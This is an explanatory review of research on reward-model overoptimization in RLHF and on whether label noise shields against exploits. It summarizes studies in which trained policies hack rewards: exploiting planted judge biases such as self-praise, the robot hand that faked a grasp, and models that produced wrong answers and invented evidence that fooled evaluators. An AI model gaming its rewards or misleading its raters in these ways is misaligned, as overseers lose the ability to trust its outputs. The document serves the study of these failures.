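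With clean labels, they found it hard to produce overoptimization by best-of-n sampling even with 12,500 candidates per prompt, which took about 700 hours on an A100, a powerful chip. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, overoptimization appeared within the same number of candidates. This agrees with AlpacaFarm's result from a separate experiment, although both used the same family of human preference data.

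They then trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores in three ways. The mean is the plain average. The worst-case score is the lowest of the five. The variance-penalized score is

mean − λ × variance of the five scores

where λ here sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose one of the five badly overrates an evasive answer:

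| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean selects the evasive answer because one large error outweighs four accurate scores, while the other two rules select the sound one. In the experiment with noisy labels, best-of-n sampling overoptimized when it used the mean but not when it used the worst-case or variance-penalized scores. With PPO, the conservative scores also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A KL penalty alone had to be twenty times as large, and it reduced performance considerably.

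Another likely reason the mean failed is that all five reward models learned from the same labels, including the same wrong ones. If the labels happened to favor answers that end on a proverb, all five models learned to favor proverbs. Averaging over seeds removes only the random variation from the training process, so this shared preference would remain in the mean.

Training each of five reward models on its own fifth of the labels wouldn't reduce the error from label noise. Each model would have roughly five times the variance from that noise, and averaging the five would bring it back to about what a single model gets from the whole dataset. Only more labels reduce that error. But separate data would at least make chance errors easier to detect, because a quirk that raters happened to favor in one fifth of the data would usually not be favored in the others.

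Even though the five models shared the same data, they disagreed much more from the start when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Their variance then grew about 2.5 times during PPO on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. When labels contradict each other, small random differences in training probably have more influence over what each model learns, so frozen noise often comes with disagreement that a cautious scoring rule can use.

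Test scores are a poorer guide to how a reward model will hold up under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data (a measure of prediction error) hold up equally well. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, however, the reward model with the highest held-out loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. The models' losses differed only slightly, so the two findings may not conflict.

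The gold standard in this experiment is also a model, and its scores depend on its own criteria for a good answer. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The two conservative policies wrote readable paragraphs, but one placed the airport about 43 miles from the city and the other about 70, so at least one was wrong.

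### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using labels from human raters. They also varied the reward models more, by training five language models from scratch with different seeds and turning each into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and model size.

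On ordinary test data the 25 reward models were nearly indistinguishable. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the accuracy of the largest models had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models agree on the kind of comparison they trained on, but elsewhere each has its own fixed errors, and these determine which response it chooses.

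Combining models with different pretraining helped more than combining models that shared it. In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, responses chosen with a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. That rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as the conservative rules for combining them, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels.

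Yet some exploits worked against every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the goal was factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary is hard to contradict. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

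The lists and the long summaries seem to have different origins. In the human comparisons of summaries, the preferred ones were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training turned this slight preference into a large change. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so there was no obvious reason in the labels to reward lists. The reward models still learned to reward them.

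Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses similar to their training data but underestimate it for very different ones. The policy moves to responses unlike any in that data, where all the reward models can make the same error. Fresh ratings from people might expose the error, because raters may not share it, but adding a sixth reward model probably wouldn't.

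They also mention an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues that separates the two cases fairly well. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point. Chance errors in the first model's labels would have contributed to this gap, because the second model was not trained on those labels. An error common to both models would have raised both scores together and looked like progress.

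### Why the tail of the errors matters

A KL penalty should limit the damage from frozen errors by keeping the policy close to familiar responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it can do so depends on how common extreme errors are. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

The penalty charges a policy for making rare responses common. Raising the probability of a response from q to α costs roughly α × log(α/q). Suppose a policy could raise its average reward by 1 point by sometimes giving a response that the reward model overrates by t points. It needs to do so only one time in t. The table gives the KL divergence this costs if errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and if they have a heavy tail in which the chance of an error above t is 1/t³:

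| Size of the error, t | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, normal errors | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 |

Under a normal distribution, extreme errors are so rare that exploiting them requires a very large KL divergence from the starting policy. The way to gain a point from normal errors with the least divergence is to shift toward slightly overrated responses in general, which takes a KL divergence of 0.5. With the heavy tail, exploiting larger errors requires less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting policy. If errors alone make the tail heavy, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy.

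If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, quality rises without limit as the developer loosens the penalty, provided that quality has no upper bound. Capping the reward also prevents the catastrophic case, but a cap can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter.

The researchers tested two open reward models on random strings of text, ordinary output from a chat model, and nonsense found by a program that searches for high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The nonsense was so improbable that using the best example 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, so a heavy tail might still exist.

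Random label noise alone probably produces errors with light tails, because an estimate that pools many noisy labels has a roughly normal error. Gao and colleagues' results are therefore still puzzling, since quality fell in their experiments, which light-tailed errors independent of quality shouldn't cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

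An example in one of their footnotes shows how little dependence is necessary. Suppose quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right. For middling responses, with a quality between −1 and 1, it makes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so no response is overrated on average. Here is what happens to the responses a search would pick:

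| Score | Average quality of responses with that score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

Quality falls by two-thirds as the score doubles. An excellent response is rarer than a middling response with an error that raises its score, and the imbalance grows as the score rises. At very high scores, average quality rises again but never exceeds 1.

Something similar could easily happen with noisy labels. A reward model has the least data on unusual responses, so luck affects its scores for them the most. If unusual responses are also worse than average, a search for high scores will drift toward them and quality will fall, even though no rater preferred them. Flipped labels would make the decline start earlier, because they shrink the real differences that hold the search back. None of these experiments measured the dependence directly, so this is the most plausible explanation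 of the AlpacaFarm and Coste results, but it is not established.

### How far a policy can safely search

Newer work mostly confirms that overoptimization depends on the amount of data, and it explains more clearly how. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model training as a choice among responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution. The chooser knows only the results of M comparisons.

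Those comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing is known about the rest. So the chooser can't expect to do better than the best of 2M draws. Optimization is limited as well, because a KL budget of K can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Putting the two limits together, and assuming that every response is a possible answer to the prompt, gives

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

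where σ is the standard deviation of quality. With 10,000 comparisons, the data allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations. With 100 million they allow 6.2. If most responses suit only a few prompts, both figures are lower.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In this example, collecting ten thousand times as much data only about doubles the budget.

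The ceiling is the same whether the labels are noisy or perfect. The proof that a policy can come close to this ceiling uses a procedure that compares every pair of responses in a set once and ranks each response by its share of wins. Because each response takes part in many comparisons, random errors average out as the set grows. Noise reduces the gain the proof can guarantee from a limited dataset, but it doesn't change how the gain grows.

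As a rough guide, flipping 25% of labels makes each one about a quarter as informative, and dividing M by four lowers log M by only 1.4. A developer who knew about the noise could tighten the KL budget slightly and lose little. The damage occurs when a developer optimizes as hard as clean labels would have allowed.

In experiments with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, formulas of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and the pattern held with noisy labels. But both the theory and the experiments define quality by the preferences that generate the labels. If raters share a preference for flattery, selecting by share of wins converges just as reliably on the most flattering answer.

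Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem, because random errors in the labels then become fixed in the policy itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of these direct methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

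Another approach is to keep weak evidence from influencing the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute overoptimization to noisy labels combined with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts such as length and phrasing. Their reward model adds up a set of non-negative factors, with a prior that most are close to zero, so a factor needs solid support in the data before it affects the score much.

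They report that this substantially reduces overoptimization. It should work well in the example of the thousand quirks, because 100 coin tosses are weak evidence for any quirk. It seems less likely to remove a preference for compliments that thousands of raters had consistently expressed. Duan and colleagues expect the same assumption to suppress biases of style and length as well, but training would tend to keep a bias that strong as one of the reward model's few important factors.

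## Whether noise makes exploits more expensive to find

A reward model keeps the random errors in its training labels, so noisy labels can give a policy new things to exploit. The shield hypothesis is more plausible without a reward model. Suppose a different person compares each pair of responses the policy writes, so that every rating has a fresh random error. These errors can't favor the same quirk for long, and the policy has to learn what raters like from unreliable answers.

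### The price of a small advantage

Suppose raters compare pairs of responses that differ only in whether they contain a compliment, and they pick the one with the compliment 55% of the time. After ten comparisons, nobody could tell this preference from a coin toss. The share observed in n comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which we can use to calculate how many comparisons are needed to detect the preference.

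To limit false alarms to 5%, we count an advantage as established only if the observed share is at least 1.64 standard errors above one half. For a real advantage to pass this test 80% of the time, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. If d is the true lead over one half, then

d = 2.49 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 1.55/d²

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. By the flip formula, random flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, so flipping a quarter of the labels halves every lead:

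| Share of comparisons the exploit wins | Comparisons needed, no flips | 25% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,860 | 15,460 | 96,600 |
| 55% | 620 | 2,470 | 15,460 |
| 60% | 155 | 620 | 3,860 |
| 70% | 39 | 155 | 970 |

A given flip rate multiplies the number of comparisons needed to find each exploit by the same factor, about 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. Large exploits still take few comparisons to find, but if the number of comparisons is fixed, the smallest exploits are the first to become undetectable. With 1,000 comparisons per feature, one could establish any exploit that wins at least 54% of the time. That threshold rises to 58% when a quarter of the labels are flipped and to 70% when 40% are.

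The Boltzmann model gives much the same picture. A compliment worth 1 point wins 73% of comparisons if β is 1 and 55% if β is 0.2, so the noisier raters raise its price from about 29 comparisons to about 620. If people really did supply every rating, this would be a serious obstacle to finding small exploits. (An auditor who looks for the same exploits with human ratings faces the same prices.)

Still, the table overstates how many comparisons it takes to find exploits. It counts the comparisons needed to test one feature at a time, but each comparison carries information about every feature on which the two responses differ. Suppose half of all responses contain a compliment, half contain a numbered list and half sound very confident, independently of each other. Half of all pairs then differ on any given feature, so about 4,940 pairs would be enough to test all three at the 25% flip rate,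 and the same pairs would test thirty such features almost as well.

Training can also favor an exploit before its advantage is statistically significant. Each rating nudges the policy toward the response that won. The nudges from random error mostly cancel, while those from a real advantage add up. After 100 comparisons, an exploit that wins 55% of the time is on average ten wins ahead, and chance typically adds or subtracts about ten. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it takes 400 comparisons for the average lead to match the typical effect of chance. So noise slows the drift toward compliments but doesn't set a minimum size below which training can't find an exploit.

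With a reward model, the developer has to collect the ratings that reveal an exploit only once. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and in one pair out of 40, only one of the responses contains a compliment. That gives 2,500 relevant comparisons, which is enough to detect a 55% preference for the compliment even if a quarter of the labels are flipped. The reward model can then score any number of the policy's responses without further human ratings.

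### Honest improvements cost the same

The formula for n depends only on how often a feature wins, so noise slows an honest improvement as much as an exploit with the same gain in ratings. If correcting a false claim about antibiotics also wins 55% of comparisons, establishing that preference takes the same 620 comparisons, or 2,470 with a quarter of the labels flipped.

At a fixed budget, a policy trained by noisier raters will have learned fewer exploits, but also less of everything else. To recover the lost quality, a developer has to buy four times as many ratings, which are also enough for the policy to find the exploits that the noise had hidden.

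Noise could still be a useful filter if honest improvements usually won by more than exploits did. This is plausible early in training. For example, answering the user's question might win 80% of comparisons, and adding a compliment only 55%. With a quarter of the labels flipped and 1,000 comparisons per feature, the policy would reliably learn the first and probably miss the second.

Later in training, the easy improvements are gone, and the remaining error may be so subtle that few raters notice it and the corrected answer wins only 53% of comparisons. If a stronger kind of flattery wins 60%, then with the same noise, 620 comparisons are enough to detect flattery's advantage, but detecting the correction's advantage takes about 6,900. On these invented figures, noise helps filter out exploits while the policy is still bad at its task, but once the policy is good, noise hinders real improvements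 more than it hinders flattery.

So far the noise has been the same for every comparison. In practice, it's probably worse for some qualities than for others. A rater can see at a glance that a response is polite, long or neatly laid out, but judging whether a drug dose is right takes knowledge and time. Ratings of substance are therefore likely to be noisier than ratings of surface features. This is an inference, but if it is right, noise favors exploits. Suppose a factual correction would win 70% of comparisons with careful raters, and a compliment would win 60%:

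| Noise | Comparisons needed for the correction | Comparisons needed for the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 155 |
| 25% flips on both | 155 | 620 |
| 40% flips on the correction only | 970 | 155 |

Finding the correction takes a quarter as much effort as finding the compliment when the ratings have no noise, but six times as much when only the correction's ratings are noisy.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give this some theoretical support, although their model concerns what an evaluation leaves out rather than how noisy it is. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In their version, an AI agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that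 the agent puts too little effort into the rest.

For example, suppose accuracy and politeness matter equally, the evaluation covers only politeness, and quality in each respect is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the agent would split its effort evenly. If it gives equal weight to the evaluation and to what its designers value, it spends only 20% of its effort on accuracy. If it gives the evaluation 80% of the weight, it spends 4% on accuracy.

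Very noisy coverage should be nearly as bad as none. Let the evaluation cover both qualities and drive 80% of the agent's behavior, but let noise cut the reward for accuracy to a fifth. Accuracy then gets about 11% of the effort. If noise cuts both rewards to a fifth, the split stays even. (Had the evaluation overrewarded politeness to begin with, equal noise would even help a little, because the agent would fall back on what its designers value. A stronger KL penalty helps in a similar way.)

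Data on how consistently raters judge is missing. A study could ask people to judge the same pairs twice, a week apart, with some pairs differing only in accuracy and others only in tone. If raters contradicted themselves more often about accuracy, uneven noise would be a real problem. If they were about equally consistent on both, the equal-slowing argument would hold and noise would favor neither accuracy nor tone.

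### Noise that protects a finite sample

In one well-developed theory, noise prevents a kind of exploitation. People who build a predictor usually keep back some data, called a holdout set, to test it on. If they test many versions on the same holdout set and keep whichever do well, they begin to fit chance patterns in that set.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who overfits to a holdout set by using it to select attributes. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation. A predictor that combined 500 of these attributes was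 right more than 63% of the time on both sets.

The figure comes from adding up many small chance correlations. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck alone. In the holdout set, their correlation with the label averages about 0.015, too little to matter individually. But 500 of these correlations add up to 7.6, against a random spread of about 22, so the total falls on the correct side 63% of the time. The policy in the previous section that combined many harmless quirks of style would benefit in the same way.

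As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which sits between the analyst and the holdout set. For each query, the program compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns little more than that they are close. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

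In the simulation, a version of Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be wrong by up to four percentage points. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good predictor. Dwork and colleagues also prove that the number of queries Thresholdout can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts the limit on queries that overfit at roughly the square of the set's size.

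Thresholdout is the best precedent for the idea that noise protects against exploitation, because the random noise in its answers stops a determined search from exploiting them. But it guarantees only that the answers stay close to the average for the whole population the data came from. If 62% of all raters prefer a flattering wrong answer, and a developer puts a holdout set of ratings behind Thresholdout, it will report a figure close to 62%, which is correct as a statement about raters. Dwork and colleagues don't discuss biased raters, but it follows from their guarantee that Thresholdout won't remove an error the whole population shares.

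Noise from raters is also a poor substitute for the noise in Thresholdout, which the program adds to its answers without changing the data. Inconsistent raters add noise to the data itself, which creates more chance patterns for a search to find.

Thresholdout also needs its budget, because without one an analyst could repeat the same query 100 times, average the answers and remove nine-tenths of the noise. When people rate every response, the cost of paying them similarly limits the number of ratings. A reward model has no such limit. It also adds no fresh noise when it scores the same response again, so a policy has no need to repeat a query.

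### Noise when faking has a cost

Noise can also make a widely known exploit less worthwhile. Economists and computer scientists study this in strategic classification, where people know the rule used to judge them and can spend money or effort to look better than they are. Security researchers have also tried randomizing classifiers to make it harder to craft inputs that fool them.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. Every applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking a 2. If the rule accepts everyone with a 2, all the unqualified applicants fake it, for a net gain of 0.5. The rule then accepts everyone and is right about only half of them.

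If the rule also accepts a random half of the applicants who score 1, faking a 2 raises an unqualified applicant's chances from 50% to 100%, which is no longer enough to make faking worthwhile. Nobody fakes, and the rule is right 75% of the time. Noisy scores have the same effect. If unqualified applicants get a 2 by luck half the time, a rule that accepts every 2 is also right 75% of the time.

The benefit depends on faking being expensive. If faking costs c, the best a random rule can achieve in this example is 50% + c/2. That is 55% when c is 0.1, but barely better than a coin toss, at 50.5%, when c is 0.01.

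In training, the closest thing to a deterrent against faking is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Noisier raters led to fewer flattering answers in the earlier Boltzmann example because the noise shrank the gain from flattery but not the penalty. But compliments are common in ordinary writing, so a policy doesn't have to move far to produce more of them.

Braverman and Garg also prove that the random rule is unstable. Once nobody is faking, the institution can see who is qualified, and it would do better to drop the coin toss and accept only applicants with a 2. Unless it can commit to the random rule in advance, applicants will expect this and start faking again. Noisy scores avoid this problem because the institution never sees the true scores.

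A developer with inconsistent raters is in between. The noise is real, but the developer can remove much of it by hiring more raters and averaging their ratings. The developer has good reason to do this because averages are more accurate on ordinary comparisons, but it also restores the reward for flattery.

The analogy has a more basic flaw, though. In this model an applicant can fake a qualification but can't acquire one, so discouraging every change is harmless. But training is meant to change the policy, and a rule that halves the reward for looking knowledgeable will usually halve the reward for learning something too.

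### How quickly a policy finds a planted bias

The calculations so far assume that a policy already produces the exploit often enough for raters to react to it. If it doesn't, waiting for the exploit to appear can take longer than establishing that it works. Suppose one trick wins 70% of comparisons but appears in only one response in 1,000. Collecting the 39 informative comparisons would take about 39,000 responses. Another trick that wins only 55% of comparisons but appears in one response in ten would need about 6,900 responses, so the policy would learn this weaker trick first.

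Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a language-model judge to study how exploits are discovered. The judge scored responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, or a rigid format. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters either to follow instructions or to answer health questions.

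In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. Its total score kept climbing while its clean score, which excluded the bonus, leveled off or fell. On a health benchmark, for example, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the point where the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring responses had both passed a threshold. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training, before any exploitation began. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones:

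| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The order isn't perfect, but the policy clearly found exploits sooner when they tended to accompany good work. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the exploited feature along with the good work, so the policy hardly has to discover it separately. Self-praise tended to appear in worse responses, so the bonus for it first had to outweigh what those responses lost on the clean score.

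No exploitation appeared during the run in the remaining two combinations, which were blessing phrases in the instruction task and format in the health task. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across them in time, but they didn't test this by training for longer.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the frequency of the feature rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the particular words every time, blessing phrases 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. In the format run, the frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and doubling the bonus made almost no difference. With particular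 words in the health task, the frequency rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

How readily a model can produce an exploit seems to limit how fast the exploit spreads, and probably also the policy's chance of finding it at all. Noise in the ratings changes neither limit, and protects against exploits only by shrinking their advantage.

The size of that advantage mattered less in this study than the inverse-square formula suggests. If discovery depended only on the bonus, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 should have made discovery about 11 times faster. With the larger bonus, exploitation began at step 70 instead of 133 in the health task with particular words, and at step 262 instead of 316 in the instruction task with the format bias.

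Flipping 35% of labels shrinks a lead by the same factor as cutting the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3. If both changes affected training equally, even that much noise would delay exploitation by less than half the time it took with the smaller bonus. Their effects may differ, because random error also slows learning of the task itself, and Wang and colleagues varied only the bonus. Their judges were also language models with an artificial bias, and real raters' biases are seldom this consistent. The same set-up could test the shield hypothesis directly by keeping the bonus fixed, adding random error to the judge's scores, and comparing how much exploitation the policy has learned when it reaches a given clean score.

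## Systematic rater errors that training has exploited

Wang and colleagues had to plant biases in their judges, but in other experiments the raters already made mistakes that training could exploit.

In the best-known early case, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which one looked better. When the task was to grasp a ball, the policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

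The raters weren't careless, but they made the error because they all watched from the same angle, and a flat picture shows depth poorly. More raters watching the same clips would probably have approved the same trick. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge. OpenAI doesn't report how noisy the ratings were in its short account of the episode.

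### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in text and code. In the reading task, evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

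These evaluators didn't supply the training signal. The researchers trained policies on three automatic rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that had learned from earlier human judgments of similar arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.
- For programming, a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so this rule imitated them.

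After training, evaluators approved more of the policies' answers, by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming. Correctness barely changed. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after training. The last column is a calculation of what a majority of 25 evaluators would have done if they voted independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing:

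| Task and reward | One evaluator | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 18% → 94% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 37% → 98% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 2% → 42% |

The increases in false approvals that Wen and colleagues report in their abstract, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60% in both cases.

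In the reading task, training made the average wrong answer so misleading that a larger panel does worse than one person at judging it. Real wrong answers vary in how convincing they are, so the true figures for a panel would be less extreme.

A few gullible evaluators can't explain the result, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Evaluators also worked at least as hard on the trained policies' answers, and in programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

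The programming ratings also give a rough idea of how much error the evaluators shared. Two evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.63, but an evaluator's rating correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only reason for evaluators to agree, their ratings would correlate at 0.49², or 0.24. The other 0.39 is agreement about something else. Averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of evaluators would raise the correlation with correctness only to 0.49/√0.63, or 0.62. Some of this other agreement may be harmless, because a program that fails one test out of 34 counts as wrong here, and people could sensibly agree that it is nearly right.

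The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained policy's passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the starting policy's passed 58%, but the trained policy's program was better at getting past evaluators. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

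Wen and colleagues also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward. Those policies became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less.

### How ordinary the training was

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and suggest that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which wasn't enough to answer the question in almost nine out of ten cases. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly.

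They repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, to over 70%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result seems fragile even when the passages are cut short.

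Wen's team replied that withholding the passage imitated raters who have no time to check it, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. This reply fairly describes some human raters, but it is a weaker defense of the text missing from the policy's input, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid leaving it out.

The challenge from Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because they retrained in only one of the three set-ups and ran no human evaluation. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect there.

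The criticism makes the reading results poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it doesn't change how people judged the answers. The policy learned its tricks from flawed automatic rewards, and the same tricks fooled people who had taken no part in the training, so the rewards and the people shared the error.

### More time to check

People might catch more mistakes if they had more than three minutes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research per question. Each person answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translating Lojban, an invented language. They chose between two answers and stated their confidence at the start, again after seeing GPT-4's answer, and again after the research. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half the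 participants also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the guidelines and 73% with them, which isn't a significant difference. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, but on average they would have scored slightly higher by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

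When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and even more confident after doing their own research. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. Some increase is reasonable if you find nothing against a usually reliable source. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right and a search would expose a wrong answer one time in five, finding nothing should raise the chance to 79%. But people who don't know a field can easily overestimate how likely they are to find a mistake in it. The guidelines didn't help much with this. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

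The participants made the error here, and they mostly shared it. Recchia and colleagues measured the variation in the log odds that participants gave to the correct answer. The standard deviation was 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions, so the variance between questions was about nine times as large. Adding participants would average out only the differences between participants.

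A majority vote would also throw away something useful. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when the answer was wrong, so their average confidence carried some information about its mistakes. A developer who knew the right answers to a sample of questions could use this to set a stricter cutoff than 50%. (Nobody trained a policy on these ratings, so the study demonstrates an error that training could exploit, not one that it did.)

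In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions of the same kind after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

These results are less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that study's transcripts. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly averaged 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing.

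Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, without the person ever finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions may simply take more conversation. But it fits well with the pattern's absence from a task about unfamiliar stories, where participants had no knowledge of their own to rely on.

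### The preference for agreement

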